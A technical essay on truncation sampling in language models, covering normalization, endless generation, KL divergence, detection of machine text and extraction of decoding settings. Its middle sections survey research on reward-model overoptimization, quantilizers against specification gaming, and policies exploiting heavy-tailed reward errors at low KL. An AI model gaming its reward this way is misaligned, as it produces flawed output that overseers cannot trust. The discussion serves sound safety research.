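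They also prove that the divergence grows in proportion to T for some models. One of their examples is an extreme version of the short and long texts above. The base model either writes a single token and stops, or writes a different first token followed by T − 1 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Top-k keeps only k/V of the probability at each uniform position, so the global probability of the long texts becomes very small, while their local probability stays the same.

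To see which distribution gives better text, Gareev and colleagues used four models from the open-source Pythia series, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They tested eight values of k from 5 to 10,000 and eight nucleus thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. For each combination, they generated 100,000 texts with the ordinary local sampler, starting from only an end-of-text token.

Sampling from the global distribution is harder because p(D) is a sum over too many texts to compute. The researchers approximated this sampling with a Metropolis–Hastings procedure, which starts from one locally sampled text and repeatedly tests another as a replacement. Here the acceptance rule only compares the products of the two texts' retained masses. If the new text has the higher product, it always replaces the old one. Otherwise it replaces it with probability equal to the new product divided by the old.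 Each run tested 500 texts and kept the last one accepted, so 200 runs gave 200 approximate samples from the global distribution.

The researchers scored the samples with MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to human text on which higher is better, and with self-BLEU, which is higher when the samples resemble one another. These are some of the results for the largest model:

| Truncation | MAUVE, local | MAUVE, global | Self-BLEU, local | Self-BLEU, global |
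|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 0.084 | 0.014 | 0.0047 | 0.1365 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 0.377 | 0.061 | 0.0015 | 0.0137 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 0.489 | 0.154 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.014 | 0.0021 | 0.1093 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.9 | 0.507 | 0.110 | 0.0008 | 0.0080 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.99 | 0.561 | 0.278 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| None | 0.587 | 0.534 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

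Local normalization scored clearly higher at most settings. The last row has no truncation, so the two distributions are the same and the difference between 0.587 and 0.534 is sampling noise. The gaps at ordinary settings are several times larger. But the table is not evidence that truncation itself helps, since no truncated setting for this model scored higher than untruncated sampling.

Gareev and colleagues found that the global samples were shorter on average, as the survival calculation would predict. They also note that repetitive loops have high retained masses, because the next repetition is nearly always in the kept set. Unlike global normalization, local normalization scales up less predictable texts relative to these loops. With k = 100, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's global sample was the start of a software licence, and its local sample was the start of a blog post about politics.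 A licence is close to fixed text, so Z was probably near 1 throughout.

They conclude that the distortion from local normalization is a useful part of how top-k and nucleus sampling work. That seems right for the models tested, but they were small, the text was in English, and no humans judged it. The global distribution was also only approximated. Scores settled after about 100 proposals, but a run can only return a text that the local sampler produced within 500 draws, so the true global distribution could be more extreme. Still, with the same tokens removed, the distribution closer to the base model produced worse text, which is a reason not to treat a lower sampler-to-base KL as a sign of better text.

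### When truncation removes the end-of-text token

Truncation can remove the end-of-text token like any other token in the vocabulary. Removing it at a single position is usually harmless, and in the middle of a sentence it is probably an improvement. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that can stop only at every second position, with probability 0.1 each time, and still stops eventually with probability 1. But if truncation removes the end token at every position from some point onwards, the text never ends.

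Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that a truncated sampler can run forever even when the base model always stops. In common architectures the network's internal values are bounded, which keeps the end token's probability above some fixed ξ > 0 at every position. The chance that the base model is still generating after t tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)^t, which goes to zero. But truncation can still remove the end token if enough other tokens are more probable. They constructed a network in which the end token always ranks last, so a sampler that removes at least one token at every position always removes the end token and never stops.

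The probabilities of all finite texts then no longer sum to one. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two letters, a and b, and an end token. At the start and after an a, it generates a with probability 0.7, generates b with probability 0.2 and ends with probability 0.1. After a b, it generates b forever. The only finite texts are strings of a's, and their probabilities sum to 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third. The text never ends with probability two thirds.

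Nucleus sampling can create this behaviour from a base model that always stops. In a modified version of the example, after a b, the base model writes b with probability 0.97, writes a with probability 0.02 and ends with probability 0.01. A threshold of 0.95 keeps all three tokens at the start and after an a, but only b after a b, so the truncated sampler is the model that Du and colleagues describe.

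The sampler-to-base KL is the finite direction for a single token, but it is infinite for these whole texts because the sampler gives probability 2/3 to endless texts, to which the base model gives probability zero. The sum over positions also grows without limit, since each further b adds −log 0.97, or 0.030 nats. If both distributions stop at 1,000 tokens, the total is finite, at about 20 nats. The global distribution includes only the finite texts, so its KL to the base model is log 3, or 1.1 nats.

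A sampler can have a small per-token KL and still never end a text. Suppose the base model ends with probability 0.001 at every position, so its texts average 1,000 tokens. A sampler that removes only the end token never stops, but its KL is about 0.001 nats per token.

Keeping the end token's probability above zero doesn't guarantee that the text ends either. Du and colleagues give an example in which this probability is always positive but shrinks exponentially with the length of the text, and the finite texts have a total probability of only about 0.70. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that a model stops with probability 1 if the end token's probability at each position t is at least some bound that depends only on t, and these bounds add up to infinity. A fixed positive minimum satisfies this condition, and so does one that shrinks like 1/t.

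Experiments can only count texts that reach a length limit. Welleck and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on Wikipedia sentences and set the limit at 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. With pure sampling, every continuation finished within the limit. With greedy decoding, 12% of continuations failed to finish for the simpler of two architectures and 1.5% for the other, while with nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.2, about 0.1% failed. They also trained a small GPT-2 model further on Wikipedia, and 38% of its greedy continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens.

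Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, ran a similar test on GPT-2 with a limit of 1,000 tokens. About 27% of greedy continuations did not finish, compared with 25% under nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.2 and 14% at 0.4. With top-k sampling at k = 2 or 4, essentially all continuations finished. The contrast makes sense because a threshold of 0.2 keeps only one token whenever the top token has a probability of at least 0.2, so nucleus sampling is often greedy, whereas k = 2 always keeps a second token.

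These thresholds are far below the usual 0.9 or 0.95, and Welleck and colleagues found that fewer texts reached the length limit as k and the threshold rose. Some of the texts that did reach it might have ended later. The experiments therefore support the theorem but don't show that endless texts are common at ordinary settings.

One remedy is to change the model so that its end probability approaches 1 as the text grows. When Welleck and colleagues did this to GPT-2, every greedy continuation finished within the limit, but perplexity rose from 20.9 to 27.3. Choi and colleagues let the end probability dip on its way to 1, for example after a point where a sentence could have ended but did not. Perplexity then matched the ordinary model's, at 20.7, but 23% of greedy continuations still reached 1,000 tokens. A stronger setting reduced this to 7% but raised perplexity to 21.6.

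A simpler remedy, also from Welleck and colleagues, adds the end token to the kept set at every position without changing the model. The end token's probability after rescaling is then at least as high as under the base model, so if the base probability never falls below a fixed positive minimum, generation still stops with probability 1. This also raises Z wherever truncation would have removed the end token, which lowers the sampler-to-base KL at that position. In the tests with a threshold of 0.2, the remedy cut unfinished continuations from 0.13% to 0.01% for one architecture and from 0.06% to 0.04% for the other. Welleck and colleagues attribute the remaining cases to the 1,500-token limit.

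## Does the KL from sampler to base model measure optimization pressure?

Optimization pressure is how hard a process pushes its outputs towards some goal. Researchers who train language models to earn a reward often measure it by the KL divergence from the trained model to the original one. For a truncated sampler, the KL divergence to the base model is −log Z per token, which measures how much selection took place. But the formula does not include the goal of the selection, so it gives only an upper bound on how far truncation has pushed a text towards any particular goal.

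### Bits of selection

A program could get the effect of truncation without rescaling anything by drawing tokens from the base model until one falls inside the kept set. Each draw succeeds with probability Z, and the accepted token v has probability p(v)/Z, as under the truncated sampler. The program needs 1/Z draws on average. That is two draws when Z = 0.5, which corresponds to 1 bit of selection, and eight draws when Z = 1/8, which corresponds to 3 bits. In the five-token example with k = 3, it is 1.11 draws and 0.152 bits.

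Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea of measuring optimization in bits in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His score is minus the base-2 log of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), someone achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. The fraction is 2/8, so the score is 2 bits.

Suppose the goal is to produce a probable token, and we measure the share by the base model's probability. In the five-token example, A scores 1 bit, B scores 0.415 and C scores 0.152. C is the least probable token that top-k keeps with k = 3, and its score is −log₂ Z for that kept set, so every draw after truncation scores at least −log₂ Z.

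Bits of selection are a poor guide to effort, though. With Z = 0.9 at each of 1,000 positions, redrawing single tokens takes about 1,111 draws, only 111 more than ordinary sampling. A program that wrote whole texts and started again whenever one contained a removed token would need about 10^46 attempts. Both methods give the same distribution, 152 bits from the base model. The first is cheap because it discards each unwanted token immediately. (If Z varied with the text, redrawing tokens would give the locally normalized distribution, and redrawing texts the globally normalized one.)

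### A limit on costs

Truncation can make any event at a token at most 1/Z times as likely, and the same limit applies to average penalties. If each token has a penalty of zero or more, the sampler's average penalty is at most 1/Z times the base model's, whatever the penalties are. For example, if the base model picks a harmful token once in a thousand draws, the sampler with k = 3 picks one at most 1.11 times in a thousand.

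AI safety researchers have proposed building agents around this kind of limit. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers". A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, for example the actions a human might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. An agent that always took the top-ranked action might choose a bizarre one that scores well because the utility function left something out. A 0.1-quantilizer, which picks from the top 10%, has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer the limit is 100 times.

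A quantilizer is a truncated distribution, so its KL to the base distribution is −log of the fraction it keeps, or 2.3 nats for the top 10%. Nucleus sampling is almost a quantilizer whose utility is the model's own probability. They differ only at the threshold, where a quantilizer keeps part of an action's probability to reach its fraction exactly, while nucleus sampling keeps the whole token.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the designer's true reward into a stated part and an unstated part. A quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee when the unstated part can be very bad but never better than some fixed amount. If the unstated part has no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and imitating the base distribution is safer.

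Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, using human play as the base. In all three, an ordinary reinforcement learner earned a high stated reward but a low true one, and the quantilizers did better. The 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation on one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only task where the guarantee applied. The limit on harm seems to have prevented the worst failures without adding much useful optimization.

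Other distributions can raise an event's probability far more than a truncated sampler can with the same small KL. Suppose an event has a base probability of one in a million. A truncated sampler with a KL of 0.105 nats can raise it to at most 1.11 in a million. A distribution that changes only that event's probability can raise it to about 1.25%, or 12,500 times the original, with the same KL.

The choice of penalty therefore matters when designing an agent. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* considers an agent that maximizes a score minus a penalty for leaving the base distribution. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each action's base probability by an exponential function of its score, and this factor can be enormous for high scores. The best policy is instead a quantilizer if the penalty is the largest log-ratio. The two penalties are equal for a single truncated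 token, so −log Z carries the stronger guarantee of the largest log-ratio.

### The same KL can serve opposite goals

In the five-token example, greedy decoding keeps only token A, which has probability 0.5, so Z = 0.5 and the KL is exactly 1 bit. A sampler that banned A and kept the other four tokens would have the same Z and the same KL, even though it would never produce A. Similarly, the KL is 0.105 nats whether a sampler removes the least likely 10% of the probability or the most likely 10%.

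*Optimisation Measures* (2023) treats KL as a measure of "disturbance", meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of any goal. It then presents Scott Garrabrant's proposal to count as optimization only the smallest disturbance that could have produced an equally good result.

Applied to top-k with k = 3, which has a KL of 0.105 nats, Garrabrant's measure gives very different answers for different goals:

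| Goal | Base model's average | Sampler's average | Smallest KL for an equal result, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid D and E | 0.90 | 1 | 0.105 |
| High log-probability under the base model | −1.27 | −1.09 | 0.037 |
| Produce B | 0.25 | 0.278 | 0.002 |
| Produce D | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

The sampler reaches its own result with a KL of −log Z, so −log Z is an upper limit on this measure for every goal. Truncation reaches the limit when the goal is to stay inside the kept set. Even when the goal is more probable tokens, which top-k seems meant to favor, about two thirds of the KL is unnecessary, because lowering the temperature to about 0.70 would raise the average log-probability by the same amount with a KL of only 0.037 nats.

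### How KL became a measure of reward optimization

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model is imperfect, raising the score too far can make the language model worse by human standards, which researchers call overoptimization.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used KL to measure how far a language model had been optimized. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and plotted the gold score against the KL from the optimized model to the initial one.

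As the KL grew, the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats and then confirmed it up to about 10, so KL was a useful scale for a fixed method.

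Best-of-n sampling draws n texts from the model and returns the one with the highest reward. To find its KL, rank each text by the share u of the base model's texts that score no higher. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1), and averaging the log of this density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. Many papers used this as an exact formula, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when every text is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to come up twice. With n = 16, their result puts the error below 0.005 nats if no text has a probability above one in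 100,000.

If truncation adds 0.01 nats of KL per token, the total passes best-of-16's 1.84 nats after about 184 tokens. After 1,000 tokens it reaches 10 nats, as much as the formula gives for the best of 60,000 texts, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried. Truncation reaches this KL without using a reward, though it may still improve the reward if probable tokens happen to make better texts.

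Gao and colleagues had warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. They pointed out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL without increasing the proxy or gold score. Much of the KL from truncation plausibly comes from such changes. Gao and colleagues also found that the two methods matched more closely when compared by proxy score, which makes sense because both methods optimize that score.

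*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also measured optimization by KL, but for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a limit on the KL explicitly as a constraint on optimization pressure. They also show what such a limit can guarantee. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the base model chooses among them without regard to reward. For a policy with a KL of K nats, the average gain in true reward satisfies

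gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0

Minimizing the right side over t gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K), which explains why the curves rise roughly with the square root of the KL.

For best-of-16, the maximum gain in expected reward is 1.92σ. Picking the best of 16 responses by their true reward would gain about 1.77σ, which is close to the maximum for its KL. By the same formula, truncation with a KL of 10 nats could gain up to 4.5σ, but it gains nothing if the choice of which tokens to keep is unrelated to the reward.

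Aouad and colleagues add a second limit, set by the data used to train the reward model. With M comparisons, of which the responses to a given prompt make up a share p, the gain is also at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). A KL much above log(pM) therefore cannot yield more true reward. They tested how the gain grows with M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Both limits are upper bounds, so a policy's KL does not determine how much true reward it actually gains.

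### The guarantee weakens over a long text

For a whole text, the limit on probability ratios is the product of 1/Z over all positions. If Z = 0.9 at every position, the limit is 1.11 for one token and (1/0.9)^1,000, or about 10^46, for 1,000 tokens. Even with a nucleus threshold of 0.95, it can reach about 10^22 for 1,000 tokens. Because no probability can exceed 1, a limit this large doesn't constrain the probability of any event that a developer would normally worry about.

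Selecting whole texts avoids the compounding. A quantilizer that kept the top 90% of texts would raise a text's probability over the base model by a factor of at most 1.11, at any length. Best-of-16 raises it by a factor of at most 16, because it can return a text only if one of the 16 draws produced it.

How much more common a bad kind of text actually becomes depends on whether truncation favours it. If Z is the same at every position and all texts have the same length, local and global normalization coincide, and the frequency of bad texts changes by the factor

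(share of bad texts that survive) / (share of all texts that survive)

If truncation keeps 99% of the probability at each token (Z = 0.99), one in 23,000 of the base model's 1,000-token texts survives, meaning that none of its tokens is cut. If bad texts survive at the same rate, truncation leaves their frequency unchanged. If one in 2,300 of them survives, they become ten times as common. The largest possible increase is 23,000-fold, which would require every bad text to survive.

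The limit can be reached, however. If the top token has probability 0.5 at every position, greedy decoding for 20 tokens always produces the same text, which the base model would produce about once in a million attempts. If that text is harmful, doubling each token's probability is enough to make a very rare harm certain.

Taylor's quantilizers have the same weakness. According to MIRI, she showed that they behave poorly in repeated games. One response is to assume that each decision causes separate harm. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions under an assumption of this kind, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. For text, suppose that each token causes its own harm, and that neither this harm nor the next-token probabilities depend on earlier tokens. If Z = 0.9 at every step, truncation would then raise the average total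 harm by at most 11%, however long the text. That assumption might be reasonable for counting swear words, but it fails for working malicious code, where the harm comes from the combination of tokens.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A policy can exploit errors in its reward even when its KL is very small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for rewards that are heavy-tailed under the base model, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. With such a reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL at the same time.

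Their construction raises the probability of a rare event, a reward above some large t, to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. Suppose that under the base model the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy could raise the chance of a reward above one million from 10^−12 to 10^−5 and otherwise behave like the base model. The average reward would rise by at least about 10, while the KL would be only 0.00015 nats. A larger t would give the same gain with an even smaller KL.

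If the tail is exponential instead, so that the reward exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the same gain of 10 requires a KL of about 10 nats when t is large. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the tail is light, limiting the KL also limits the average reward. They extend the heavy-tailed result to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text.

The extra reward may not come from better text. If the tail consists of reward model errors, the policy produces a flawed text once in 100,000 attempts, and the rest of its output is no better than before.

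Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They caution that training might not find the low-KL policies in their proof. Still, they expect future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common elsewhere.

Truncation cannot reproduce this construction at a single token. The policy above makes its rare event ten million times as likely, but a sampler with Z = 0.9 can make an event at most 1.11 times as likely, so the average of any non-negative reward that depends only on that token can rise by at most 11%.

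Over a whole text, whether a low KL rules out the exploit depends on how Z, the probability mass kept at each step, varies. If Z is constant and texts have a fixed length, truncation makes every surviving text more likely by the same factor, and the log of that factor is the KL. A low KL then still rules out the exploit, because making a text ten million times more likely requires a KL of about 16 nats, which nucleus sampling at 0.95 cannot reach in fewer than 315 tokens.

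If Z can differ between texts, a low KL no longer rules out extreme rewards. Suppose the base model opens one text in 100,000 with some unusual phrase, and truncation doesn't change the probability of the phrase or of any text that starts differently. After the phrase, truncation keeps only texts with a reward above one million, making each of them ten million times as likely. The average KL is only 0.00016 nats because almost no text contains the phrase, yet the sampler produces the same extreme rewards as the policy that Kwa and colleagues describe. Top-k and nucleus sampling ignore the reward, so they would do this only by accident, but a rule that chose the kept set by predicted reward could do it systematically.

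Limiting the ratio doesn't make selection by a faulty reward useful, either. Kwa and colleagues also study a process that keeps only texts whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is effectively a quantilizer. They assume that the reward is a text's true value plus an independent error whose tail is much heavier than the true value's. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected texts returns to the base model's average, because nearly all of them score high because of error.

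Truncation can prevent some exploits by removing the tokens they need. When Kwa and colleagues searched directly for token sequences with high rewards, the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model. It had 133 tokens, so the log-probability averaged about −10 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of one in 24,000. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps such improbable tokens only where the distribution is very flat, so it almost certainly could not generate this sequence.

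## What does the infinite direction say about lost coverage?

The base-to-sampler KL is infinite whenever the base model can produce a token that the truncated sampler cannot, such as D or E in the five-token example with k = 3. This infinity has a practical meaning in data compression and hypothesis testing, but both also show that it carries little information.

### Tokens without a codeword

A compression program stores common tokens as short strings of bits and rare tokens as longer ones. The ideal length for a token with probability q(v) is −log₂ q(v) bits, and good methods come close to this over a long text. If a code designed for q is used on tokens drawn from another distribution p, the average number of extra bits per token is KL(p‖q).

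| Token | Length in a code for the base model, bits | Length in a code for the sampler, bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.848 |
| B | 2.000 | 1.848 |
| C | 2.737 | 2.585 |
| D | 3.837 | no codeword |
| E | 5.059 | no codeword |

The base model's code can store the sampler's text, but it uses 0.152 more bits per token than necessary, which is the sampler-to-base KL, because it reserves strings for D and E, which never occur in that text. The sampler's code saves 0.152 bits on each A, B or C that the base model generates, but one token in ten is D or E, which the sampler's code cannot store.

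Adding a string that means "a removed token follows" would fix the sampler's code. This is equivalent to giving D and E a small positive probability, which makes the divergence finite.

The same problem affects perplexity, which is calculated from the average code length. If truncation removes even one token of a human text, the text's perplexity under the sampler is infinite, so researchers cannot use ordinary perplexity on human text to choose between truncation settings.

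### Proof against the sampler, evidence for it

Suppose a tester sees n independent tokens and must decide whether they came from source a or source b, wrongly rejecting a at most 1% of the time. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the lowest achievable chance of mistaking b's output for a's shrinks roughly like exp(−n · KL(a‖b)).

Let a be the truncated sampler and b the base model, with the same retained mass Z at every position. The tester can look for removed tokens and attribute the text to the sampler if there are none. This test never rejects the sampler's text, and n tokens of the base model's text pass with probability Z^n, which shrinks at the rate the lemma gives. With k = 3, this probability drops below 1% after 44 tokens.

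Now swap the roles, so that the tester may wrongly reject the base model at most 1% of the time. The tester attributes the text to the base model only if it contains a removed token. The sampler's text never passes this test, so the chance of mistaking it for the base model's is exactly zero, and an infinite KL is the only value that fits. But the tester still has to wait for the base model to produce a removed token, and the infinity does not depend on how long this takes:

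| Lost mass | Sampler-to-base KL, nats | Base-to-sampler KL | Tokens needed for a 99% chance of a removed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.000000001 | infinite | 4.6 billion |
| 3% | 0.030 | infinite | 152 |
| 10% | 0.105 | infinite | 44 |
| 50% | 0.693 | infinite | 7 |

Losing one billionth of the probability therefore scores the same as losing half, whether the removed tokens were gibberish or the best available words.

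This test requires the model's probabilities, the prompt and the sampler's settings, and it only works on unedited text. If a person changes one word of a sampled text, the new word may include a token that truncation removed, and the test then proves only that the sampler did not produce that exact version.

### Working out the settings from the output

Someone who can query a model but doesn't know its settings has the related problem of telling whether a token that never appears was cut or is just rare. Any token that does appear must be in the kept set. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) gives the chance that an allowed token with probability r never appears in N draws as (1 − r)^N. For a token with probability 1%, this is about one in 1,100 after 700 draws. The paper's attack needed 700 queries to recover k = 30 and 8,000 to recover k = 100, since larger kept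 sets include rarer tokens.

In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used fewer queries by choosing prompts with many almost equally likely answers, such as a request for random nouns. They counted the distinct answers to two such prompts. The counts should match under top-k sampling, while under nucleus sampling the prompt with more plausible answers should give a higher count. On four open models with k between 1 and 500, their estimates of k were off by 0.9 to 2.3 on average.

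They also tried the method on the ChatGPT of December 2022 and January 2023. Four prompts gave nucleus thresholds between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81, but they could not check the result. When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die, it returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. Truncation could explain this, but so could a model that gives the other six numbers almost no probability even before truncation.

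### Is truncated text easier to detect?

Most detectors compare machine text with human writing and rely on statistical averages, so they don't need to find a removed token. An early example is *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), a tool that shows readers these statistics. It raised the share of generated texts that people detected from 54% to 72%.

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, compared samplers directly. They generated text with GPT-2 Large and trained a separate classifier for each sampler. They also tested university students who had first worked through ten examples. These are the accuracies on excerpts of 192 tokens, where guessing would score 50%:

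| Sampler | Classifier | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Top-p, threshold 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| No truncation | 79% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect but the easiest for the classifier. It rarely contained an odd word that a person would notice, but it overused common words. The 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of top-k text, whereas it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share of human text.

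The classifier detected nucleus text barely more easily than untruncated text. *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2021) likewise found nucleus text harder to detect than top-k text. However, *DetectGPT* (2023) reported that top-k sampling with k = 40 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.96 both made detection easier on average. Its detectors relied on the probability or rank of each token, and truncation raises the average log-probability.

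Recent work finds that detection depends heavily on the settings. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested 37 configurations and found that some detectors went from near-perfect to useless when only the repetition penalty changed. (This setting lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.)

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect machine-generated text from only two features, the average log-probability of a text and the variety of its phrases. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. AUC averaged about 0.97 over 1.8 million generated texts. Looser truncation made detection harder, and AUC fell from 0.978 at a nucleus threshold of 0.6 to 0.935 at 0.95.

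They then tested whether text is harder to detect when the sampler removes fewer of the tokens people use. For Qwen2-7B, a rule that excluded 4.1% of human tokens gave an AUC 0.14 lower than nucleus sampling at 0.9, which excluded 9.2%. For GPT2-XL, the same rule cut the excluded share from 9.2% to 6.1%, but the AUC rose slightly. Lost coverage therefore seems to explain only part of why some models' text is detectable.

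### Is the tail an artefact of training?

Losing part of the base model's support would do no harm if that part were only noise. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) argue in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that much of the tail is noise, and that it comes from the infinite direction of KL divergence. Ordinary training minimizes the KL from human text to the model, so the loss would be infinite if the model gave zero probability to a word that then appeared. Because a model cannot learn exactly which words are impossible in every context, training pushes it to give every word a little probability.

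Hewitt and colleagues represent the base model as a mixture:

base model = (1 − s) · true distribution + s · smoothing distribution

The smoothing distribution is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and s is its share. Truncation is meant to undo the smoothing by recovering the words that have nonzero probability under the true distribution.

They illustrate the damage with a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four. When they smoothed it by mixing in a uniform distribution, its text turned to nonsense soon after it drew a word to which the original model gave zero probability. That word created a context that did not appear in the training data, so the model could draw the next word only from the uniform distribution.

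The mixture also implies that truncation should keep any word with more than a tiny probability. If s is at most 0.2 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, smoothing alone gives each word a probability of at most about four in a million. Any word well above that must be possible under the true distribution. Yet nucleus sampling at 0.95 can remove a word with a probability of 4%, which is 10,000 times what smoothing could account for.

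Hewitt and colleagues therefore proposed two rules based on probability floors. Epsilon sampling removes every word below a fixed probability, such as 0.0009. This works badly where the distribution is very flat, since none of 10,000 equally likely words would pass. Eta sampling lowers the floor at such positions, so all 10,000 would pass. In their larger human comparison, with GPT-2 Large, judges preferred eta sampling in 53% of cases and nucleus sampling in 40%.

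Lowering the floor at flat positions assumes that the model's estimates are better there, which Hewitt and colleagues call probably their most tenuous assumption. Assuming nearly uniform smoothing is doubtful too. Finlayson and colleagues report that after "Taylor", a GPT-2 model gave the word fragment "Sw" a probability of 0.0022, more than the 0.0017 it gave "Hanson". They suggest that "Sw" scored highly because its internal representation resembles that of "Swift". Errors of this kind favour particular tokens, so they can be far larger than uniform smoothing would allow.

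### What the threshold guarantee requires

Finlayson and colleagues' guarantee for threshold truncation assumes that the model never understates any token's true probability by more than a fraction f of that probability; the errors need not be uniform. Any probability that the model wrongly adds to one token has to come from the others. Those tokens can lose at most a fraction f of their total true probability, which is at most 1, so the model cannot overstate any token by more than f. A token with a true probability of zero therefore gets at most f from the model, and a sampler that keeps only tokens above f removes every such token.

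The assumption is very strict at realistic thresholds. With a floor of 0.0003, the guarantee holds only if the model never understates any token's probability by more than 0.03%. If the model might understate some token's probability by half, the floor would have to be 0.5, and at most one token could survive. Finlayson and colleagues also derive a general limit on understatement from the model's smallest predicted probability, but for a vocabulary of 50,000, that limit would require a floor of at least 0.99998. The theorem shows how truncation could work, but it doesn't justify the settings people use. It also fits nucleus sampling poorly, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge, because the nucleus threshold limits total probability rather than the probability of each token.

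The guarantee also ensures only that truncation removes impossible tokens, not that it keeps possible ones. It is unclear how many tokens are impossible, since human writing includes typos, quotations and invented names. If every token has some chance of appearing, the guarantee is trivially true because there are no impossible tokens to remove, and every truncated sampler loses part of the true distribution.

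A probability threshold also cannot remove "Sw" and keep "Hanson" when "Sw" has the higher probability. Finlayson and colleagues tried to overcome this limit using the structure of the model's last layer. GPT-2 XL computes about 50,000 token probabilities from only 1,600 internal numbers, so it cannot adjust them all independently. Their method identifies tokens that could have received their probability solely because of this restriction, and it kept "Hanson" while rejecting "Sw". Judges preferred its text to eta sampling's by only 43% to 38%, with the rest tied.

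### Valid words that truncation removes

Hewitt and colleagues' best-known example is a document that starts with "Donald". GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps only "Trump". The sampler-to-base KL at that position is only 0.041 nats, even though no other surname can follow. Finlayson and colleagues list a similar distribution, where the removed tokens include "Glover", at 0.6%, and "Sterling", at 0.2%. After "My name", nucleus sampling keeps "is" and removes "was".

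The same behaviour can also be useful. When a prompt listed several countries' capitals and ended with "The capital of Ghana is", nucleus sampling kept only the start of "Accra", while the floor-based rules also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that nucleus sampling may be better for answering questions. The base-to-sampler KL is infinite in both cases, so it cannot show whether truncation removed an actor's name or prevented a mistake.

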